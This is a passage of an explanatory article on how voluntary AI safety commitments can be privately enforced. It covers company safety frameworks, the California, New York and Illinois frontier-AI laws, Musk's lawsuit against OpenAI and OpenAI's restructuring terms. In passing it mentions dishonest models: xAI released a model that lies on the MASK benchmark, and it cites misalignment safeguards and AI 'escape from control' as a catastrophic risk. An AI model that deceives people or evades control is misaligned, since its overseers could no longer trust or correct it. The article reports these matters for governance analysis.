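# Private enforcement of voluntary AI safety commitments

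## What the commitments are and what it takes to enforce one

Voluntary AI safety commitments are safety promises that AI companies make without being legally required to. Since 2023 the largest developers have told governments, customers and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and hold back models they cannot make safe enough. Private enforcement means that someone other than a government makes a company keep its commitments, in court or through other pressure. Possible enforcers include donors, stockholders, investors, consumers, injured users, nonprofits, employees and contract partners. US law matters most here because most of the companies and lawsuits are American.

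Whether any of these people can act on a broken promise depends heavily on which document contains the promise and who received it.

### Who promised what, and to whom

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) gave the White House eight commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarise them, the companies undertook to:

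1. attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), with outside help;
2. share information about risks with governments and with one another;
3. protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run a stolen model;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark AI-made sound and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
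7. research risks to society;
8. put AI to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The White House attached no penalties to the commitments and set up no way to check progress. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies again made commitments to governments, this time from several countries. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that every major US developer promised world leaders to maintain and follow a safety framework, a published policy saying which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The article is based on tracking by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework, Google the Frontier Safety Framework, xAI the Risk Management Framework and Anthropic the Responsible Scaling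 Policy (RSP). The frameworks aren't addressed to a particular recipient, and each company posts its own on its website for anyone to read.

Other promises have a definite recipient. A company's charter, the founding document it files with a state, can commit it to a public mission, and stockholders are best placed to invoke that commitment. This matters most in a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' profits. Contracts with customers, suppliers or government agencies can contain safety terms, which the company owes to the other party. A company that sells shares also makes statements about its safety work to the people who buy them.

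### One invented promise, five requirements

Suppose a company says, "We will test every model before release," and then releases an untested model. Anyone who wants a court to act needs a binding duty, standing, proof of breach, a useful remedy and a reason to pay for the lawsuit.

The enforcer's position is worst when the chief executive made the declaration at a government ceremony. US contract law enforces bargains, in which each side gives something for the other's promise, and here nobody gave the company anything. Courts make an exception for people who reasonably relied on a promise and were harmed as a result, but it is hard to name anyone who changed their plans because of a speech about testing. A fraud claim does not help much either, because a statement about the future generally counts as fraud only if the speaker did not mean it at the time.

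Standing is a person's or group's legal right to bring a particular claim. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. Federal judges therefore dismiss suits from citizens who are alarmed by an untested model but are in the same position as every other citizen.

A plaintiff must also prove that the company broke its commitment. The company holds the records of what it tested, and a plaintiff normally gets to see them only after a judge has found the complaint specific enough to proceed. The wording of the commitments can also be disputed. An afternoon of automated questions is arguably a "test", and it may be unclear whether an update to an old model counts as a "model" or whether early access for chosen customers counts as a "release".

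Even a plaintiff who got past all this would struggle to win anything useful. Damages compensate for losses, and an untested model that hasn't yet hurt anyone hasn't caused any. The plaintiff would want an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, which here would require the company to withdraw the model until someone has tested it. But lawsuits take years, and AI companies replace their models within months. The case would also be expensive, and winning it would benefit everyone the model might have harmed without producing any money to pay the lawyers.

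Put the same seven words in another document and the answers change:

| Where the promise stands | Duty | Who could sue | Proof | Remedy | Reason to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge at the White House or a summit | None that a private person can normally enforce | As a rule, nobody | What the company chooses to publish | None | Publicity |
| Published safety framework | None by itself; some state laws now add one | The state attorney general; others need a separate legal claim | Company reports, leaks | Civil penalty | Weak for private parties |
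| Charter of a PBC | Directors must weigh the stated purpose | Stockholders with a large enough stake | Company records that stockholders can demand | Court orders to directors | Weak for most; any damages usually go to the company |
| Contract | Full | The other party; an outsider only as a third-party beneficiary, someone the contract was meant to benefit | Whatever access the contract grants | Damages, termination, sometimes an order to perform | Strong if the partner's own interests suffer |
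| Statement to investors | To avoid misleading them on important facts | People who traded the shares | Documents showing what the company knew | Damages for investment losses | Strong when losses are large |

No party in the table has everything it needs to enforce a commitment. A contract partner has the firmest duty to rely on, but may care more about price and delivery than public safety, and may not want to fall out with a supplier it needs. Investors often have the money and motive to sue, but the duty a company owes them concerns candour, so the company could meet it by announcing that it no longer tests anything.

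Someone injured by an untested model could also sue for negligence, even if the developer's promise to test was not binding. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, drawing on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, points out that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most developers test before release because they all promised to, testing becomes part of reasonable care, and a developer that skipped it may be found negligent. This route is available only after someone has been hurt.

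### Disputes over what the words mean

Problems interpreting "test", "model" and "release" arise in practice. Gallagher describes three disputes in which a company's defence depended on how to read its own framework.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Critics argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the wording.

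The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so that model's evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had run further safety evaluations. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that the new Deep Think had been running on that model.

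xAI's case looks the plainest. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Gallagher is a critic of these companies, and a judge hearing both sides might accept one or two of the explanations. The cases do show that a company's own reading of its commitments stands unless somebody has the power to overrule it. No independent body had that power before any of these releases.

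### How companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to check a whole set of promises. They divided the text of the eight White House commitments into 30 verbatim excerpts, used each as a yes-or-no indicator, and scored all 16 signatories on every one, making 480 judgments. Two of the researchers made each judgment independently. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The researchers counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

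The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the group that joined in September 2023.

The 16 companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and none met all three indicators. Only Anthropic disclosed an insider threat programme. The companies also scored low on commitment four, which covers rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4%.

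A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may have kept its promise without publicising it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories never undertook to publish what they were doing, and they have good reasons not to describe in detail how they guard model weights. Several signatories also do little model development, so the promise hardly applied to them. High scores can also overstate compliance. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-made content, largely because many of them make no audio or image models and passed automatically. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

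So the scores are a poor measure of which companies kept their commitments, but a rather good measure of how much an outsider can find out, which matters more to a private enforcer. Eighteen months after the first signatures, a researcher willing to read hundreds of company documents could confirm about half of what the companies had promised. Some of the rest was too vague to confirm. Wang and colleagues cite the pledge to "empower" trust and safety teams as one example, and recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment.

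### The right to rewrite

A company can also change its promise. This is the main weakness of safety frameworks, which companies can amend on their own. Anthropic's RSP is the clearest example.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with required protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

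Anthropic's people gave two reasons for the change. The better known is competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive, identified by Gallagher as chief scientist Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense with rivals "blazing ahead". The other reason, from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, bears more directly on enforcement. Karnofsky said that under the old rule Anthropic felt enormous pressure "to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting them could have triggered a ruinous slowdown. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. Still, a company that enforces its own strict promise has a motive to misread its own tests, and the motive grows with the strictness of the promise.

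Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely considered its commitments broken, and as a matter of reputation they have a case. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. The policy's text had also warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. In court the insider's point would probably win, because judges do not enforce a promise that the promisor may drop whenever it likes, which contract lawyers call illusory.

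Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also provides for published risk reports and external review of them. An enforcer therefore has a weaker duty to point to but potentially more evidence. By the time Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, the company had issued nine versions of the policy in under three years, five of them in 2026.

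Other companies have withdrawn promises as easily. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the pledge in early 2025. Wildeford, who describes the case, notes that companies face minimal immediate consequences for withdrawing commitments.

A company can rewrite its framework only for the future. If it says in March that it is following its framework and it is not, that statement is false even if the company changes the framework in April. State legislators have stepped in to address such false statements.

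### Three state laws that turn promises into duties

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which the law defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised criminal conduct or escape from control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company assesses dangerous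 capabilities, uses outside evaluators and secures unreleased model weights. The developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new model.

The law bars companies that build frontier models from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", whether about the danger their models pose or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such a statement about their "implementation of, or compliance with" their own frameworks. Both rules exempt a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

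If the company that promised to test every model wrote that promise into its SB 53 framework, skipping a test now violates state law, and so does falsely claiming to have run it. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. When Gallagher wrote, in 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, so the maximum is roughly half an hour's revenue. The company could also have avoided liability by promising less, because SB 53 prescribes the subjects of a framework but leaves most of the substance to the developer. The developer may also weaken the text later, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

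Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already used this leeway. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept the more detailed RSP as a voluntary policy. Gallagher reads the legal document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. California's attorney general could respond that the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk is not confined to any one document, so a false claim about the RSP could break it. The attorney general could also argue that the statute defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that this definition fits the RSP fairly well. Defenders of the light approach, such as the policy writer Dean Ball, reply that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good standards into law.

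New York and Illinois have followed California's model closely. The details below come from the text of New York State Senate bill *S. 8828*, the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
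| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who may sue for the penalty | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

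The last row matters most to private enforcers. New York's act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both state that they create no private right of action. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, although employees who report dangers can sue over retaliation. All three laws also leave rights and remedies under existing law intact. The law firm Akerman, writing about the Illinois bill, called it an open question whether private plaintiffs could use a violation to support a claim under a general consumer protection statute. The same question arises in California.

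The Illinois act may help private parties most by giving them evidence. It requires independent audits, a requirement that California's legislators removed from SB 53 before passage, according to the California Legislature's own analysis. From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year, with no financial ties between the two, to check whether the company complies with its framework. The auditor must get access to unredacted material, and the company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. A stockholder or customer who learned from such a report that a company had skipped its promised tests would still have no claim under the Illinois act. But they would have evidence of a kind that Wang and colleagues could rarely find, which they could use in a claim under some other law.

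## Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding mission

Unlike with the White House commitments, a donor had paid for OpenAI's first promise. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public's benefit, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, gave it about $38 million. By the time of the trial, it was a for-profit business worth $852 billion with a nonprofit attached. Musk argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning property given for a charitable purpose that the recipient must legally use for that purpose.

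Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. He had already met the standing requirement, which stops most outsiders, and the judge's reasoning on that point helps show what a donor to an AI nonprofit can enforce. The promise in dispute concerned OpenAI's structure more than its safety practices. The founders had agreed early on that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but Musk said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

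### The gifts and the 2017 emails

Most of the early history comes from Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the January ruling that sent the case to trial. Musk's gifts included $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million in office rent, which he paid until September 2020. (In an earlier order the judge had put the total at more than $44 million.)

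In 2017 the founders came to think that building artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area, would take more money than donors would give. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever leaned towards adding a for-profit affiliate. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, but insisted that OpenAI remain philanthropic. On 20 September he lost patience and emailed the others that they should either start something of their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding them until they committed to staying. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman gave similar assurances.

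Brockman also kept private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained during the lawsuit. In November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote that he did not want to claim they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with social aims.) Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

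The hard part of a fraud claim over a broken promise is proving what the speaker privately intended. Brockman's notes are about as strong as such evidence gets, but they could show either that he was deceiving Musk or that he was warning himself not to make a promise he might not keep. Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could reasonably find deception.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 but kept paying its rent. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which would pay employees and investors a capped return. The cap was above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in any remaining returns only after investors reached it. The nonprofit also moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary.

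Altman had kept Musk partly informed. He sent Musk a draft term sheet in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. When the press reported the story, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new arm. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told him the size of the cap or how much the nonprofit had transferred.

### A "toss-up" in March 2025

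Musk first sued in early 2024, for breach of contract (Fortune, 2025). He dropped that suit and filed a new one in federal court in August 2024. He later added antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, a major OpenAI investor. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, and xAI, the AI company Musk started in 2023, also joined as plaintiffs.

OpenAI was by then planning to restructure, and Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to freeze the plan until trial. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that they are likely to win, that they will otherwise suffer harm no later ruling could repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour an injunction. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she noted that there was no contract or gift agreement, only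 emails and social media posts. In one exchange from June 2015, Altman proposed a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world" and Musk replied, "Agree on all." The emails were suggestive, but OpenAI had evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. She called Musk's likelihood of success a toss-up, which wasn't enough for an injunction.

The rest of her analysis favoured Musk. She wrote that if a trust existed, the public interest and the balance of fairness would support an injunction. She also agreed that the public suffers irreparable harm when a charity uses tax-subsidised donations to turn itself into a business. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford, in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), read her as thinking that there might well be a trust but that she needed more evidence. The judge offered a fast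 trial that autumn on this claim alone.

The judge also dismissed Musk and Zilis's claim over self-dealing, meaning transactions in which a nonprofit's directors have a financial interest of their own. Under the California statute, the attorney general can bring such a claim. If the attorney general joins the case, so can the nonprofit itself, a current member, director or officer, or a "relator" (a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue). Musk and Zilis were only former members, and the attorney general had not replied to their request to become relators. Musk was a founder and former co-chair who had given tens of millions of dollars, but none of this gave him the right to sue under that statute, and he could continue only as a donor.

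The trial didn't open until late April 2026. OpenAI had completed its restructuring in October 2025, so Musk could no longer ask the court to block it and had to ask the court to undo it instead.

### How a donor came to have standing

In its motion for summary judgment, which asked the court to decide the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk could not enforce a charitable trust even if he had created it. That was once the law nearly everywhere. The beneficiary of a charity is usually the public, so courts left enforcement to the attorney general, who acts for the public.

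California's Supreme Court loosened the rule in 1964, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*. Leaving enforcement entirely to the attorney general had practical drawbacks, and the court saw "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". It held that a trustee, or anyone else with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust, could sue. The court wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public, but it did not have the same concern about the few people responsible for a charity's affairs. Justice Traynor also said, in a passing remark that does not bind later courts, that donors who direct their gifts to particular purposes have an interest too.

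*Holt* also brought the Restatement (Second) of Trusts into California law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, writes and updates the Restatements, which summarise judge-made law. This one, from 1959, was bad for Musk because it listed the settlor, the person who creates a trust, among those who may not sue.

In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeal court let a donor sue over the conditions of its gift, rejecting the university's argument that only the attorney general could object. The donor had endowed a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on conditions that included support for basic research. If UCLA failed to meet them, the money was to go to another of the state's medical schools. The donor complained that UCLA had taken the money without hiring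 anyone qualified.

The American Law Institute later reversed its position in the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, which, in a section published in 2012, lists the settlor among those who may enforce a charitable trust. According to its commentary, settlors have a special interest in the trust's purpose, and society benefits when charities honour donors' reasonable expectations.

OpenAI objected that no California court had adopted this change. Gonzalez Rogers answered that California courts routinely consult the updated edition, as one did in a 2022 dispute over Narcotics Anonymous, and that OpenAI had found no case requiring them to adopt it one provision at a time. She added that even without the new rule, Musk had a special interest because he had kept a right to advise on where his money went and had some evidence that he had attached conditions to it. OpenAI also argued that California's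 charitable trust statute did not apply to a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. She rejected that argument because OpenAI had its headquarters, its charitable assets and most of its activities in California.

Her first ground is more useful to other donors because it covers anyone who creates a charitable trust. It is also easier to challenge on appeal because it depends on California's highest court following a 2012 text that contradicts the 1959 text the court relied on in *Holt*. *L.B. Research* also supports this ground, but the donor in that case had a written agreement that set out the conditions and where the money should go if UCLA failed to meet them, while Musk had emails.

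### Money that passed through other hands

Musk made his cash gifts to OpenAI through intermediaries. The early ones went through YC.org, a charity that took in money for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax-exempt status. Later ones went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction immediately and later recommends which charities should get the money, but the fund's sponsor legally owns the money and may ignore the recommendation. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the money and so lacked the kind of injury a federal court requires.

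OpenAI relied mainly on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, turned away a donor who complained that his fund charged excessive fees. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished the case on several grounds. Pinkert had sued his fund, while Musk was suing the charity that received the money. Pinkert had never had any say over fees, while Musk had a right to recommend grants and had used it. Neither side could point to an occasion when a fund sponsor failed to pass Musk's money on to OpenAI. Pinkert had also put no restriction on his gift. This distinction assumes that Musk had restricted his, which OpenAI denied and nobody had yet proved.

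She also reasoned, as a practical matter, that a great deal of charitable money now goes through intermediaries, and that a ruling for OpenAI would have left much of it without a donor who could enforce its purpose.

### Whether there was a trust at all

Standing only gave Musk the right to argue that a trust existed. To prove it, he had to show that he had intended to create a trust, that it held property and that it had a charitable purpose. The property requirement was easy to meet because he had given money. OpenAI's best argument was that Musk had simply given to a charity whose mission he liked. Under the Third Restatement, an outright gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, while a gift for a specific purpose such as medical research does.

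Musk testified that he had attached his two conditions, and OpenAI denied it. Gonzalez Rogers held that such conditions could create a trust even though they described what OpenAI already was. For example, a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust, although the hospital would do that research anyway. Whether Musk had attached the conditions was a question of fact, which she left for the trial.

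The wording of OpenAI's founding documents could have helped either side. OpenAI declared that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", which sounds firm, but it said only that it would "seek to" open-source its technology "when applicable".

She also kept Microsoft in the case on a claim that it had knowingly helped OpenAI break its duties to donors. In March 2018, after Altman had shared plans for a commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its staff could build a closed, for-profit business on top of it. If a claim like this succeeded, investors could become liable for promises a company broke with their money, and they might start asking about those promises before investing.

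### The three-year limit

The trial lasted three weeks. Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury, whose findings she could reject, and kept any decision on remedies for herself. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), they answered only the first question on the verdict form, which concerned timing.

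A claim for breach of charitable trust had to be brought within three years. The clock starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong, or has enough information that they ought to have discovered it. Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so he lost if his clock had started before August 2021. The events that the two sides argued over, most of them set out in Gonzalez Rogers's January order, give very different deadlines:

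| Event | Date | Deadline if the clock started then |
|---|---|---|
| Altman sends Musk draft terms for the for-profit arm | August 2018 | August 2021 |
| OpenAI announces the for-profit arm | March 2019 | March 2022 |
| Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment | July 2019 | July 2022 |
| Musk writes publicly that Microsoft has essentially captured OpenAI | September 2020 | September 2023 |
| Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion more | January 2023 | January 2026 |

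Musk's suit was timely only if the limitations period began with the 2023 deal that removed the caps on investors' profits. He said that OpenAI had changed gradually, that its public announcements had revealed little, and that the breach became complete, or at least visible, with that deal. OpenAI replied that he had known about the for-profit arm since 2019 and had suspected something even earlier. In his deposition, Musk said that he "started to suspect that he was being swindled" in 2017. The judge had twice declined to decide the timing herself because the evidence conflicted. Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors concluded he had had enough information years earlier.

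Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims the same day, including the one against Microsoft. She said that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been ready to dismiss on the spot (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

The time limit makes it hard to enforce a promise that a company abandons gradually. If the period began with the March 2019 announcement, it ended eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A donor who sued promptly would have had little evidence against OpenAI's claim that the subsidiary put its mission ahead of investors' returns, because Brockman's notes and the details of the asset transfer came out only through Musk's suit. But the limit also protects people who built or invested in a company while the donor took no action. Musk had the term sheet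 and the announcement, and asked only for a public statement that he had no stake. California gives its attorney general more time, ten years, to enforce a charitable trust.

### What no court has decided

Because the jurors decided only whether Musk sued in time, nobody has ruled on whether his gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI broke it. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality", as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told reporters that the verdict was substantive because it meant Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor. That overstates the verdict, since the jurors decided when Musk knew enough to sue and didn't have to decide why he waited.

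They also left open whether a court would be willing to take apart a company of OpenAI's size. Musk wanted Altman off the board, the for-profit structure unwound and up to $150 billion paid for charitable purposes. The judge began hearing evidence on remedies while the jury deliberated. Musk's expert witness, who attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the donations, had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted with news of the verdict.

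Musk announced on 19 May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. A week later, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that his lawyers were preparing the appeal. The appeal will be difficult because appeal judges defer to a trial court's findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the timing question was factual. If Musk won, he would probably get another trial on whether there was a trust, and OpenAI could again challenge his right to bring the claim.

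The rest of the lawsuit is still pending in the trial court. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed another federal judge to mediate the antitrust claims and everything else that had not reached final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Nine days later, Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported an order that could lead to a hearing on the antitrust claims, though they doubted the claims were strong.

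### Why Musk sued, and who else would

OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the case was an attempt to harm a competitor, and a good deal of evidence supports that. Musk had started xAI in 2023, the year before he sued. In February 2025, while asking the court to stop OpenAI from transferring its assets to a for-profit, he offered on behalf of a group of investors to buy all of them for $97.4 billion. Gonzalez Rogers remarked that the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

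A selfish motive would not have defeated a valid claim by someone with standing, and any money Musk won was to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. His motive does help explain the timing, though. He had little reason to sue between 2019 and 2022, but by 2024 OpenAI was enormously valuable and he had a rival company. In the jury's view, the legal claim he had in those earlier years no longer existed by then.

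A donor without a rival company would have little financial reason to bring such a case at any time. Musk's took nearly two years to reach a verdict, and a donor who enforces a charitable trust wins nothing personally, because the money stays in charity. The donor also risks being countersued. PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed* reports that OpenAI countersued over what it called a "years-long harassment campaign", and that the judge allowed the claim to go ahead. People who cared about the mission but had given no money had even fewer options. A group of former employees could only file a brief in support.

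Few other donors could have brought Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI has put its total donations at roughly $130 million, so only a small number of people and foundations gave enough to justify suing. Anyone who gave without naming a specific purpose made an outright gift and has no trust to enforce. The best-placed alternative was probably Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that announced $30 million for OpenAI in 2017. As part of that arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who later helped design Anthropic's scaling policy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy might well have had better paperwork than Musk, but because Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI created the for-profit arm, it would have had even more trouble arguing that it learned the truth only in 2023.

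Most other leading AI developers began as ordinary companies or parts of them, so they never took donations. Their funders are stockholders, who have different rights from donors. A donor to a new AI nonprofit could do better than Musk by putting the conditions of the gift in a signed agreement, stating who may enforce them, requiring the nonprofit to give notice before it moves assets or staff, and suing within three years of the first breach.

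### The terms OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, didn't need to establish standing. Both had spent months reviewing the restructuring, and OpenAI needed them not to oppose it. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had completed the restructuring. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the corporation's stock. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the restructuring to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

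California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object, on conditions. The main terms concern control and safety:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not stockholders' financial interests.
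- A safety and security committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can order the company to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

As written, these terms are much stronger than anything in the White House commitments. They give a committee the power to stop a release, which is close to what the "test every model" promise in the previous section lacked. OpenAI also can't quietly rewrite the terms, as it can its Preparedness Framework, because it owes them to two public officials with legal power over charities.

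Private parties gain very little from the undertakings OpenAI gave to the attorneys general. Courts generally presume that members of the public cannot enforce an agreement between a company and a government unless its terms show that the parties intended to let them. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court followed this approach and refused to let clinics sue drug makers over pricing agreements the makers had signed with the federal government, although the agreements existed to get clinics lower prices. A donor or ChatGPT user who sued over OpenAI's terms would face the same objection. If the company released a model against the committee's orders, the donor or user could complain to Bonta or Jennings and hope that one of them acted. Stockholders in OpenAI Group may have a claim under the law on public benefit corporations, if they hold enough stock.

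Under the terms, the Foundation is the private body with real power, because it can replace the company's directors without going to court. When the restructuring took effect, however, every company director also sat on the Foundation's board. The Delaware conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who did not also sit on the company's board. Even then, the Foundation could need the votes of the company's directors to remove them.

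## Who can enforce Anthropic's public benefit charter

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with stockholders instead of donors. Its Delaware charter commits it to the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its public benefit purpose. Until November 2026, Anthropic's stockholders were founders, employees and private investors. It then sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

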